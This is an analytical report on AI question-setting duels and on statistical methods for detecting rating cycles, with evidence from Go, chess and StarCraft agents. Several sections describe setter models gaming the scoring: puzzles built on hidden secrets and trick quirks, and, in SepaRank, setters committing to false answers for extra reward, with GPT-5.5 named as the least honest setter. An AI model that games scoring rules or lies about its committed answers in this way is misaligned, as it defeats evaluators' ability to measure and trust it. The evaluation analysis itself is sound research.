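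Setters made their puzzles harder as duels went on, but they gained little from it. Answerers solved 594 of the 918 puzzles set on the first turn and 490 of those set on the last. The last turn had 57 more stumps and 47 more invalid puzzles than the first, so the setters' losses from invalid puzzles nearly cancelled out their gains from stumps.

Henniger and Poesia list arithmetic slips and misunderstandings of Python among the recurring causes of invalid puzzles. GPT-5.5 wrote an otherwise sound puzzle about elliptic curves but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant it reproduced from memory. Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle it expected negative zero to solve, but Python raises an error on division by zero, so no input worked.

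There are good reasons to penalise such mistakes. Without a penalty, a setter can take a chance on puzzles it barely understands, and Henniger and Poesia regard a model's ability to recognise its own limits as part of what a duel tests. But the rating combines this ability with setting and answering. How much each counts depends on the size of the penalty, and the results give no basis for choosing that size.

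Xu and colleagues drop invalid problems from MathDuels, so a setter who writes one loses only the chance to use it. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) includes a question-setting game called Marbles that penalizes setters for easy questions. The setter takes a chip from the answerer if the answer is wrong and gives the answerer one if it is right.

The Marbles rule's penalty for easy questions hurts a cautious setter like Haiku less than it seems to, because it applies to both models and cancels out. If A stumps B with probability u and B stumps A with probability w, A's margin over a pair of valid questions is (2u − 1) − (2w − 1), or 2(u − w). That is twice the margin from counting stumps, so the same model wins.

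The scoring rule rewards caution when the penalty for an invalid question is larger than for a solved one. If the penalty were one chip for either, a setter would risk no extra penalty by attempting a harder question, and its score would depend only on how often its questions stumped the solver. By that measure, GPT-5.5 at low effort is a much better setter than Haiku.

### How the penalty can create a cycle

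As derived earlier, cycles cannot occur if each model has one setting strength and one answering strength, and the two models in each contest set equally many valid questions. Adding a one-point penalty for invalid questions makes cycles possible. The stump rates in this invented example cover only valid questions.

| Setter | Valid questions | Stumps X | Stumps Y | Stumps Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
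| X | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Y | 70% | 30% | – | 90% |
| Z | 90% | 20% | 10% | – |

Suppose X and Y each set one question for the other. X's question produces no points for either side. Y's question is invalid 30% of the time, which gives X an average of 0.30 points. It is valid the other 70% of the time and stumps X in 30% of those cases, which gives Y an average of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 points. X therefore wins by an average of 0.09 points.

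Y's questions do much better against Z. They earn 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 points and lose 0.30, for a gain of 0.33. Z's questions earn 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points against Y and lose 0.10, a net loss of 0.01, so Y wins by 0.34.

Z beats X by 0.08 points, because Z's questions earn 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and lose 0.10, while X's questions again produce nothing. This completes a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Longer duels do not remove the cycle, because no turn in any of the three pairings favours the overall loser.

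Each model still has a single strength in each role. If X's answering strength is 0, Y's is about 0.8 and Z's is about −3.0. The setting strengths are about −0.8 for Y and −1.4 for Z, and X's is far below both. Y is therefore better than X in both roles, yet it loses to X.

The cycle arises because the penalty is the same against every opponent, but the reward for a hard question depends on the opponent. Y's hard questions are worth the risk of a penalty against Z, which answers poorly, but not against X.

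In this example, a larger or smaller penalty would restore a consistent order. With a penalty below 0.7 points, Y beats Z and X, and Z beats X. With a penalty between 1.8 and 2.7 points, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z. Only penalties between 0.7 and 1.8 points produce the cycle, and The Token Games uses a penalty of 1 point.

If the organisers rated single turns, the best fit would put Y first, X second and Z last. That order predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Averages over all opponents, like those for Haiku and GPT-5.5, can't show whether the real tournament contained such a cycle.

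### Tricks and secrets

A valid question can also be hard only because its answer is the setter's secret. If the setter asks for a number it has secretly chosen, the question has a definite answer, but ability doesn't help the answerer find it. Programming puzzles exclude this simple version because the function has to test the input, so a line that checks whether x equals 7 reveals the number.

One-way calculations avoid this obstacle. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from their product can be practically impossible. A setter can choose the primes, publish the product and ask for one of its factors. The function then only checks that x divides the product, which reveals nothing about the primes.

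A hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length, offers a similar opportunity. A good one is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the setter can hash a secret phrase and ask for a text with the same hash. In both cases, the setter starts with the solution and may be unable to find it from scratch.

DeepSeek V3.2 tried a small puzzle of this kind, asking for a number x such that x⁵ leaves a remainder of 754241 when divided by 1022117. Computing the remainder from x takes only a few multiplications. Finding x from the remainder is much easier for anyone who knows that 1022117 is 1009 × 1013. But the puzzle was invalid because DeepSeek miscalculated the remainder.

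Questions that depend on secrets would undermine the ratings. If every model used them, every setting turn would be a stump, so margins would shrink to zero and duels would end in draws. If only some models used them, those models would beat stronger opponents just because they knew the method or chose to use it.

The two most successful setters in The Token Games, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, favoured topics that lend themselves to secrets. GPT-5.4 stumped its opponents on 60.4% of its setting turns. Henniger and Poesia had a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, label the topics of the puzzles. Cryptography was GPT-5.5's most common topic, appearing in 50.7% of its puzzles, and 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing.

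Such puzzles were also unusually hard. Three models attempted all the valid puzzles outside the duels. They solved 45% of those about cryptography and 36% of those using HMAC, a method that combines a hash with a secret key, compared with 94% of those about manipulating digits. Setters whose puzzles stumped these three models also tended to stump their opponents in the duels. Henniger and Poesia take this as evidence that the duels measure real difficulty, but puzzles that depend on a secret would produce the same pattern because they stump every model.

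They also reply more directly that either the setter or its opponent in the duel solved 95% of the valid puzzles. To test the setters, they gave each one its own puzzles again without its notes.

This figure is less reassuring than it seems because it includes the 7,141 puzzles that opponents had already solved. The puzzles in doubt are the 2,090 that opponents failed to solve. Setters solved about 77% of those on the second attempt, so nobody solved the other 23%.

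| Setter | Puzzles that stumped the opponent | Setter solved again without notes | Nobody solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 332 | 99 (23%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 254 | 19 (7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 195 | 46 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 131 | 74 (36%) |
| All 18 models | 2,090 | 1,611 | 479 (23%) |

A puzzle that nobody solved doesn't necessarily depend on a secret. Setters failed on 456 puzzles that their opponents had solved, so some failures were just bad attempts. A setter's success on its second attempt also doesn't prove that the puzzle can be solved without a secret. A model asked to choose a "random" prime or password may choose the same one again, and so guess a secret that no other model could recover.

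A better test is whether another strong model can solve the puzzles. GPT-5.4 failed only five valid puzzles in the entire tournament. It faced 42 puzzles from GPT-5.5, so even if all five failures were among them, it solved nearly all of GPT-5.5's valid puzzles. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles were about cryptography, so most of those can't have depended on a secret.

The evidence about GPT-5.4's own puzzles is weaker but supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 also faced 42 of them, and it failed only 12 valid puzzles across all its opponents. Even if all 12 were GPT-5.4's, GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles, assuming the usual 6% were invalid. A strong enough opponent could therefore solve most of the puzzles, although some of the rest may have relied on secrets.

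The setters' limited ability to calculate may have helped, because hashing a new secret phrase by hand is laborious and error-prone. A published value is safer to use, but other models may also know it. GPT-5.5 set a puzzle based on the first Bitcoin block, where the answer was one of about four billion possible numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the number instead of searching for it.

Accepting any input that works also means that a model may not need to find the secret behind a question. DeepSeek wrote a puzzle based on RSA encryption whose intended answer, 233341700023, should have required some number theory, but GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked.

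Trick puzzles can depend on a narrow quirk, even though they don't hide information. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a string made only of letters that evaluates to itself in Python. The answer was "x", because the puzzle's function had already stored the answerer's string in a variable called x. GPT-4o failed to find it. Such puzzles test close reading of code, but it isn't obvious that they should count as much as a long piece of mathematics.

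The automatic judge can also award a stump for a formatting error. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer to another of Gemini's puzzles but enclosed it in backticks, which are often used to format code. The judge rejected the answer, and Gemini got the point.

### Making setters answer their own questions

In SKATE, a contest by Gould and colleagues, models predict what code will output, which makes secrets much less useful. The code contains everything needed to answer, so the setter has to work forwards from it like the other models and gains no advantage from a calculation that is hard to reverse.

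The setter must answer its own question, and the ranking counts only answers, so the setter gains no lead from a question that it can't answer either.

A computer runs the code to find the correct output, so the setter doesn't have to know the answer in advance. A question is invalid if the code doesn't run, if the setter can't supply nine different wrong answers, or if it is too similar to one the setter has already asked. The setter has three attempts per round to write a valid question. If the setter misjudges the output of its own code, the question is still valid, but the setter's score for answering goes down.

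The game lasted 50 rounds. To limit the effect of guessing, the organisers asked each model the same question repeatedly until they had a stable estimate of how often it was right. Each time, the model chose between the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones, in varying order.

The prompt promised each model one point for writing a valid question and one for every question it answered correctly, including its own. These points were only an incentive and didn't affect the ranking. They give a model no direct reason to make its rivals fail, because an easy question earns the setter two points, the same as a question only the setter can answer. A hard question is better only for a model that cares about its lead. An easy question puts the setter one point ahead of each rival, while a question only the setter can answer puts it two points ahead.

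At first, the six models often misjudged which questions they could answer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with questions that they found too easy, while the other three started with questions they couldn't answer. Most then moved towards questions between these extremes. Claude Haiku 3.5 never wrote a question that it could answer correctly more than 55% of the time.

Gould and colleagues based their finding that models can favour themselves only on questions that the setter got right more than 55% of the time. Four of the five remaining models did better relative to their rivals on their own questions than on any other model's, and the fifth came close.

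The filter alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose every model had an even chance of being able to answer any question, regardless of who wrote it. If only the questions that the setter could answer were kept, the setter would score 100% on them and its rivals would still score 50%. A fairer test would select questions by the setter's results on one set of attempts, then compare all the models on questions of similar overall difficulty.

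### Rewarding questions that divide a group

SKATE still needs questions whose answers a computer can check. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, July 2026) proposes SepaRank, a contest with no judge.

The setter asks a question with two possible answers and secretly commits to one of them. Several answerers each report a probability for which answer it chose. The setter's reward is the spread of those probabilities, measured for example by their variance. If p is the probability an answerer gave to one of the answers, its loss is

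(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the setter committed to that answer and 0 if it committed to the other. The organisers compare each model's setting reward and answering loss with the rest of the field in every round, then give the two equal weight.

A secret should earn the setter nothing under this rule. If nobody can tell whether the setter is thinking of an odd or an even number, the best report is 0.5, and when everyone reports 0.5 there is no spread. A very easy question earns nothing either. Here are some invented cases with five answerers:

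| Question | Reported probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for everyone | 0.95 from all five | 0 |
| A secret that nobody can know | 0.5 from all five | 0 |
| A secret, with one overconfident answerer | 0.5 from four, 0.95 from one | 0.03 |
| Hard for two of the five | 0.95 from three, 0.05 from two | 0.19 |

The third row shows that the protection depends on answerers recognising when they don't know. In the experiments, GPT-4o mini favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time but remained confident. Its average loss was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always reporting 0.5. If the pool contained many such answerers, the scoring rule would reward some questions that nobody can answer.

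A more serious weakness is that the rule scores answerers against the setter's committed answer, even when that answer is false. Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds, with five answerers per question. In one version of the contest, the questions were about the output of programs, so running the programs showed which committed answers were false. About 87% were true, but setters earned 2.4 times as much reward for false answers as for true ones.

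The likely reason is that false answers make answerers' probabilities diverge. Suppose a program outputs 1 and the setter commits to 0. Answerers that trust the setter report a high probability for 1, and those that suspect a trick report a low one, which creates the spread that benefits the setter. The trusting answerers also suffer large losses, which helps the setter because the organisers score models relative to one another.

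GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and was also the least honest setter, alternating between true and false answers on the same type of question. Some of the 2.4-fold difference may therefore reflect GPT-5.5's skill as a setter rather than the effect of lying. Separating the two would require comparing true and false answers from the same model. Claude Opus 4.8, whose committed answers were true 97.5% of the time, finished lower than expected in this version. It included explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, which made them easier to follow.

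Answerers can limit their losses if they know who set the question. In a separate test that revealed the setter's identity, Qwen 3.7 Max noticed that one setter had previously committed to the answer that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. It then reported 0.5, which capped its loss at 0.25. If all the answerers did this, an unreliable setter would earn nothing.

The rules also allow questions with no single correct answer. One was whether the answerer's own player name was on a list of five. Models on the list could truthfully answer yes and the others no, so the question could divide them perfectly without measuring their abilities.

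Han and colleagues point out that a setter could also increase the spread by combining many small questions into one that asks whether a set of statements are all true, although no model did this. If one answerer is 99% sure of each statement and another is 90% sure, their reports differ by 0.09 on a single statement. If they treat 20 such statements as independent, their probabilities for the whole set are about 0.82 and 0.12. This may be a fair way to make a question harder, but it also turns a small difference in confidence into a large reward.

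Organisers could avoid rewarding false answers by running each program and discarding any question whose committed answer doesn't match the output. This would bring back the judge that SepaRank is meant to avoid, and it would work only for questions that a program can settle.

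## How to detect cycles and measure their size

Models of equal overall strength can form a cycle if each one sets questions on a topic that a particular rival finds hard. Suppose A writes only geometry questions, B only probability and C only number theory, and they stump one another at these rates:

| Setter | Stumps A | Stumps B | Stumps C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 20% |
| B | 20% | – | 60% |
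| C | 60% | 20% | – |

Suppose model A stumps model B with 60% of its questions and B stumps A with 20%, so A's margin over a pair of turns is 0.40. The rates are the same when B plays model C and when C plays A. In duels of 14 turns, as in The Token Games, A would beat B about 91% of the time and lose about 3%. But because the cycle is perfectly even, all three models get equal ratings, which predict an even contest for every pair. Rating asking and answering separately doesn't help, because each model on average stumps its rivals with 40% of its questions and fails on 40% of theirs.

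### Whether models specialise

MathDuels limits this kind of specialisation by making every setter write five problems in each of six areas. Xu and colleagues found that answerers solved 82.5% of the discrete mathematics problems and 92.2% of those in probability and statistics. These figures average over all answerers, so they don't show whether different models struggle with different topics, which a cycle of specialists requires.

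Models in The Token Games choose the topics of the puzzles they set, and some chose topics that no other model did. Henniger and Poesia found that GPT-5.5 wrote all 27 puzzles labelled as elliptic-curve cryptography, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 11 about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing functions. But these topics made up less than 4% of each model's puzzles, too few to decide many duels.

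Better evidence comes from the puzzles that three fixed answerers attempted outside the duels. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 87% of the puzzles set by GPT-5.5 at low effort, and Qwen3.8 27B solved 64%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzles, Qwen led 72% to 67%. If one number described each answerer's strength, the stronger answerer would do better on every setter's puzzles, however much the puzzles varied in difficulty. But Qwen's lead on Gemini's puzzles is only about twice its standard error, and it is one of 18 comparisons, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even a real reversal would show only that some setters' puzzles favor particular answerers, which can happen without a cycle.

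### Counting circular triads

The oldest measure of cycles is the number of circular triads, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted in 1940. A circular triad is a set of three competitors in which each beats one of the others and loses to the other. If every pair has a winner, any longer cycle includes three competitors who form a circular triad (*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, 2026), so counting triads is enough to find out whether any cycle exists.

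The count doesn't require checking each triple. If n is the number of models and w is the number of opponents a given model beats,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over all models of w(w − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. In a triple that isn't circular, exactly one model beats both of the others. A model that beats w opponents beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so the sum is the number of triples that aren't circular.

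The number of circular triads is the number of triples minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all models, where w is a model's number of wins. The Token Games has 18 models, which form 816 triples. If the top model beats all 17 others, the next beats 16 and so on down to zero, the sum is also 816 and there are no circular triads. The count is highest when the wins are as even as possible. With nine models on nine wins and nine on eight, the sum is 576 and the count is 816 − 576 = 240. This matches the maximum for an even number of models, (n³ − 4n)/24, given in *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023).

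If coin tosses decided every pairing among 18 models, about 204 of the 816 triads would be circular, because the three pairings in a triad have eight equally likely sets of results and two of those are cycles. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the ratio of the number of circular triads to the maximum possible number. It is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. For 18 models with coin-toss results, it averages 0.15.

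When draws are allowed, a triple is also inconsistent if A draws with B, B beats C and C beats A. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that four competitors can have at most two inconsistent triples without draws but four with them, so the maximum of 240 does not apply when draws are allowed. Organisers of question-setting duels can avoid many draws by comparing total points across all of a pair's duels.

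### Cycles that come from luck

Three equally good models will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many duels they play, because luck decides which model finishes ahead in each pair. More duels make false cycles rarer only when the models differ. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time, which makes the results additive. A false cycle then appears 22% of the time with one duel per pair, 16% with five, and less than 0.1% with 101.

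A large pool can produce many of these false cycles. If 18 models are spaced 100 Elo points apart, each pair meets once with no draws, and the results follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the expected number of circular triads is about 22. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that false cycles in an evenly spaced pool like this occur mostly among closely ranked competitors. Their expected number grows in proportion to the size of the pool, while the maximum possible number grows with the cube of the size.

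The coefficient of consistency is therefore hard to compare between pools. It averages about 0.91 in the 18-model ladder. Extending the ladder to 36 models raises it to about 0.97, although each contest is just as noisy as before.

A fairer comparison is with simulated tournaments. The analyst fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the real results and uses them to simulate the whole tournament thousands of times, with the same number of duels per pair and a realistic share of draws. If the real tournament has more circular triads than 95% of the simulated ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

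A likelihood test uses each pair's win rate as well as which model won more often. It compares how probable the results are under the Bradley-Terry model with how probable they are when every pair has its own win rate. For 18 models, the ratings have 17 free values, and there are 153 separate win rates. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and each pair has played many contests, the statistic averages about 136 (153 minus 17) and exceeds 164 only 5% of the time. Six duels per pair are too few for that approximation, so the threshold should also come from simulation.

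This test detects any failure of additivity, including failures without a cycle. In the earlier results, A scored 75 points against B, B scored 75 against C, and A scored only 60 against C. There is no cycle, because A beats B and C, and B beats C, but with 100 contests per pair the statistic is about 23, far above the threshold of 3.8 for three models. With the same scoring rates and six contests per pair, the statistic would be only about 1.4, and the test would miss the failure.

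To show that a cycle is real, an analyst has to establish the winner of each of the three pairings. A model that wins 60% of its duels against another needs about 100 of them before its lead is twice the standard error. Resampling the duels within each pair shows how often the cycle reappears. But an analyst who searches 816 triples for the most convincing cycle will usually find one that looks stronger than it is, so the analyst should search one half of the duels and check the result on the other half.

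*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test for results recorded as margins instead of wins and losses. The test adds up the squared differences between each pair's average margin and the margin the ratings predict, then compares the total with what noise would produce. In simulations with 30 competitors, ten contests per pair and a cyclic pattern among only four competitors, the test detected the pattern 82% of the time. The circular-triad count detected it 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. That count leaves out the size of the margins, and a pattern can distort margins without changing many winners.

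They also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected additivity in all of them, with p-values from below 0.00001 to 0.045. For the 2023–24 season, they identified 12 of the 30 teams as part of cycles. That number is less reliable than the test because it is based on the few games each pair played and doesn't allow for luck. If the same kinds of team formed cycles every year, the lists from different seasons should overlap more than random lists would. Two random lists of 12 teams would have in common about a quarter of the teams that appear on at least one of them, and many of the published overlaps are near that level. Home advantage and injuries might also explain some of the additive model's poor fit. Injuries have no equivalent in language models with fixed weights, but the order of play can still affect results.

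### Splitting margins into a rating part and a cyclic part

Counting cycles doesn't show how much they matter. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Nash averaging, measured this with a Hodge decomposition, which splits a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part they can't.

If every pair of models has a margin, each model's rating is the sum of its margins divided by the number of models in the pool. The rating part of a pair's margin is the difference between the two models' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest. These ratings minimize the sum of the squared cyclic parts.

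In the earlier example of a penalty that creates a cycle, X beats Y by 0.09 points, Y beats Z by 0.34 and Z beats X by 0.08. X's rating is (0.09 − 0.08)/3, or 0.003. Y's is 0.083 and Z's is −0.087.

| Pairing | Margin | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Y against Z | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Z against X | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

With three models, the cyclic part is always the same for every pairing if the pairings are taken in order around the loop. Here it is large enough that the lower-rated model wins two of the pairings. The squared margins add up to 0.130 and the squared cyclic parts to 0.087, so two-thirds of the total is cyclic, compared with all of it in the example of three specialists.

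A large cyclic part doesn't always mean there is a cycle. In the two-ability example, A beat both rivals and B and C were level, so there is no cycle. But about 17% of the squared margin is cyclic, because A beat B and C by different margins even though they were level with each other. Three models form a cycle only if the cyclic part is larger than the rating part in every pairing where the two have opposite signs.

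The cyclic share also depends on the scale. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of each pair's odds instead of the margin, so the cyclic part is zero exactly when the results are additive. On this scale, the cyclic share is 5% for the earlier results of 75, 75 and 80 and 42% for those of 75, 75 and 60, although neither set contains a cycle. Unlike raw margins, log odds are infinite when one model has won every contest against another, which is common when each pair meets only a few times.

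Chance also inflates the cyclic share. In a pool of 18 models, the ratings have 17 free values and the cyclic part has 136, so if all the models were equal, about 89% of the squared margin would be cyclic on average. A published share would mean little without a simulation of how much noise alone would produce.

### Adding terms for who suits whom

Once the cyclic part is clearly larger than noise, an analyst can try to predict it. Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which gives each model extra numbers besides its rating. In the simplest version, model i has a rating r and two further numbers, u and v, and

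log odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

The last two terms change sign when i and j swap places, so one model's advantage is always the other's disadvantage. If each model is plotted at the point (u, v), three equally rated models spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next one anticlockwise.

They tried this on eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo, and a program called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle.

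| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and multidimensional Elo predicts all three correctly. Across all eight programs, the square root of the summed squared errors was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because multidimensional Elo fits two more numbers per program to just 28 pairings, and the comparison uses only games included in the fit.

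Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and model results using only terms of the form uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, a single term of this kind produces either a consistent order or a cycle that includes every player. When the order is consistent, v can be made positive for every player, and i beats j exactly when uᵢ/vᵢ is larger than uⱼ/vⱼ. A single term can therefore represent a transitive order even when the results are not additive. It can reproduce the earlier scores of 55, 95 and 55 exactly and rank A first, whereas Elo ranked B first.

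The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2016, describes each player with two longer lists of numbers, a blade for how it attacks and a chest for where it is vulnerable. In one version, i gains an advantage over j when i's blade is close to j's chest and j's blade is far from i's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where rock's blade is at scissors' chest, scissors' blade is at paper's chest, and paper's blade is at rock's chest.

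Another version, set out in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024), multiplies the lists instead of measuring distances:

advantage of i over j = bladeᵢ · chestⱼ − bladeⱼ · chestᵢ

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If each list has one entry, this is the extra term in the simplest multidimensional Elo.

This model suits question-setting contests well, because the blade can stand for the topics a model sets and the chest for the topics it fails. In the example of specialists, A's blade and B's chest would both have a high value for geometry. Recording stump rates in both directions gives more information about these values than recording only who won each duel, because it separates how well each model attacks from how well it defends.

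Blade-chest models need a lot of data. With d entries in each list plus an ordinary rating, each player has 2d + 1 numbers to fit. A pool of 18 AI models has only 153 pairings, but d = 4 already requires fitting 162 numbers. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) reports that blade-chest models work well when d grows in proportion to the number of players, which gives them roughly as many numbers as there are pairings. The fit is also hard to compute, and there is little guidance on how to choose d.

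### Predicting contests left out of the fit

Adding parameters to a model never makes it fit past results worse, so a fair comparison has to rely on contests that weren't used to fit the models. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) follows Chen and Joachims's procedure. It fits each model to a random half of the contests, uses another 20% to choose settings such as d, and measures how well the model predicts the remaining 30%.

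The usual score is the log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the result that occurred. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. The extra terms capture real differences in how particular AI models fare against each other if they lower the log loss on new contests, but they are probably fitting noise if the improvement is limited to the contests used in the fit.

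Even held-out prediction needs a lot of data to detect small cycles. Suppose every pairing in a cycle splits 60–40 while the ratings predict 50–50. Predicting with the true win rates would give a log loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for the ratings. It would take about 400 held-out contests for that gain of 0.020 to reach twice its standard error. The Token Games ran 918 duels in total, so holding out 30% would leave about 275 for the test.

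Results can also be hard to reproduce. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* describes the blade-chest model as state of the art for prediction, but *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* couldn't match Chen and Joachims's exact results for it using the published code. It quoted their best figures instead, which came from a version that uses 101 numbers per player (d = 50).

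For question-setting contests, the split should keep all the attempts at a question together, because different models' attempts at the same question are related. In The Token Games, both models see a duel's earlier puzzles, so whole duels should stay together. Leaving out whole pairings is a stricter test, because the fitted model must then predict the result between two opponents from their results against others.

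### Cycle tests in the published contests

Neither The Token Games nor MathDuels reports a test for cycles. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, by Marro and colleagues, does report stump rates from which circular triples can be counted. None of the 56 triples among its eight models is circular, whereas about 14 would be if coin tosses decided each pairing.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. All four strong models beat all four weak ones, so a triple that mixes the two groups can't be circular. Only the eight triples within the groups, four in each, could have been. If coin tosses had decided every pairing within the groups, there would still have been no circular triads about 14% of the time.

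Henniger and Poesia publish ratings and totals for each role, but no table of head-to-head results. The formula above needs only the number of opponents each model beat, but they don't report that either. They have put the duels online, so others could calculate it.

The repeated duels suggest where false cycles would be most likely. In about 32% of their pairings, GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20 won at least one duel and lost at least one against the same opponent with the same model going first. This happened in 6% of pairings for GPT-5.4, at the top of the table, and in none for GPT-4o, at the bottom. The high rank correlation between the tournament's three repetitions doesn't show whether there are cycles, because a real cycle would also recur each time.

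Xu and colleagues report each model's ratings but not how often each setter stumped each answerer. Even a full grid of those results might not settle the question, because it would contain at most 30 problems for each pair of setter and answerer. Answerers fail about 12% of problems on average, so a typical margin between two models has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Many neighbours in the table are probably closer than that. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, for instance, are only six rating points apart overall. In SKATE, by Gould and colleagues, every model attempts all of each setter's questions, up to 50 per setter, so a similar grid would be somewhat more precise.

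Future contests may provide less evidence about cycles. Henniger and Poesia expect it to become infeasible for each new model to play every earlier one, and note that Bradley-Terry ratings need only a fraction of the pairings. But those ratings estimate the missing results by assuming that results are additive. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect a failure of that assumption if the pairings contain no closed loops. To save money and still check for cycles, organisers would need to choose pairings that include many complete triples, and repeat them often enough to distinguish a cycle from luck.

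## Evidence from agents trained to play games

Board games and video games provide far more match data than question-setting contests do, because programs can play each other thousands of times and websites keep records of human games. In these data, cycles are most common among players of middling strength, and the best players are easier to rank. But researchers have trained programs that beat a superhuman Go program in most games and still lose to amateurs.

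### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed that the possible strategies in games people play for enjoyment form the shape of a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. A strategy here is a complete plan for what to do in each position. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height shows how many strategies form cycles with one another.

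The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything else. In the middle, players of similar strength have different styles, and some styles counter others. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that style matters less as players improve, so results near the top depend mostly on skill.

The narrow top has a firmer explanation in games like chess and Go, which involve no chance or hidden information. These games have a perfect strategy that at least breaks even with any opponent over two games, one from each side of the board. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so a perfect strategy can't be part of a cycle. This argument doesn't cover players who are very good but not perfect.

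Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that the middle can be very wide. They construct strategies that each encode an identifying number in their early moves. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists who should win, and play to produce that result. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, so any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies is possible, including a cycle through all of them. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies often lose on purpose, so the proof doesn't show that real competitors form cycles.

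For evidence about more realistic players, the paper examines nine games: Go and Quoridor, each on two small board sizes; 3×3 Hex; Connect Four; tic-tac-toe; a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses; and the video game StarCraft II. Each board game had about 1,000 agents built from standard search algorithms, including some that tried to lose. The agents differed in how far they searched, which changed their strength, and in their random seed, which changed their behaviour.

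They counted the cycles of three that passed through each agent and also used Nash clustering. This method first finds a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of agents that no single agent can beat on average. The agents in the mixture form the first cluster, and the method then repeats the process with the rest. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster alone, while rock, paper and scissors share one. Large clusters therefore suggest cycles, although agents that always draw with each other can also share a cluster.

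All nine games had their largest clusters at medium strength and smaller ones towards both ends. Some games that theorists study didn't fit this pattern. In Blotto, each player secretly divides a fixed number of units among several fields and wins the fields where it has more. Any fixed division can be beaten, so strong players must keep varying theirs. The clusters in Blotto kept growing as strength increased. Kuhn poker, a version of poker played with a three-card deck, showed a similar pattern.

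All nine games showed a narrow top, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the board games were so small that a deep search could play perfectly or nearly so, and perfect players can't form cycles. The wide middle may also be partly artificial. Agents with the same algorithm and search depth differ only in their random seeds, so some of their cycles may come from chance instead of playing style.

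The 900 StarCraft II agents all came from training a single system, AlphaStar. Later agents had trained to beat earlier ones, which made the earliest look as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the result describes AlphaStar's agents more than StarCraft II.

### Human chess games

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using more than a billion games from two chess websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. Most pairs of people play each other too rarely to compare directly, so the study divided the rating scale into narrow bands and treated each band as one competitor.

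The result for two bands was the average score in games between their players, with equal weight for each colour. If the sample had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues used the score that the Elo formula predicts. They then applied Nash clustering and counted cycles of three.

Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 in every year studied, and the largest clusters contained about 50 bands. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar spinning-top shape in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

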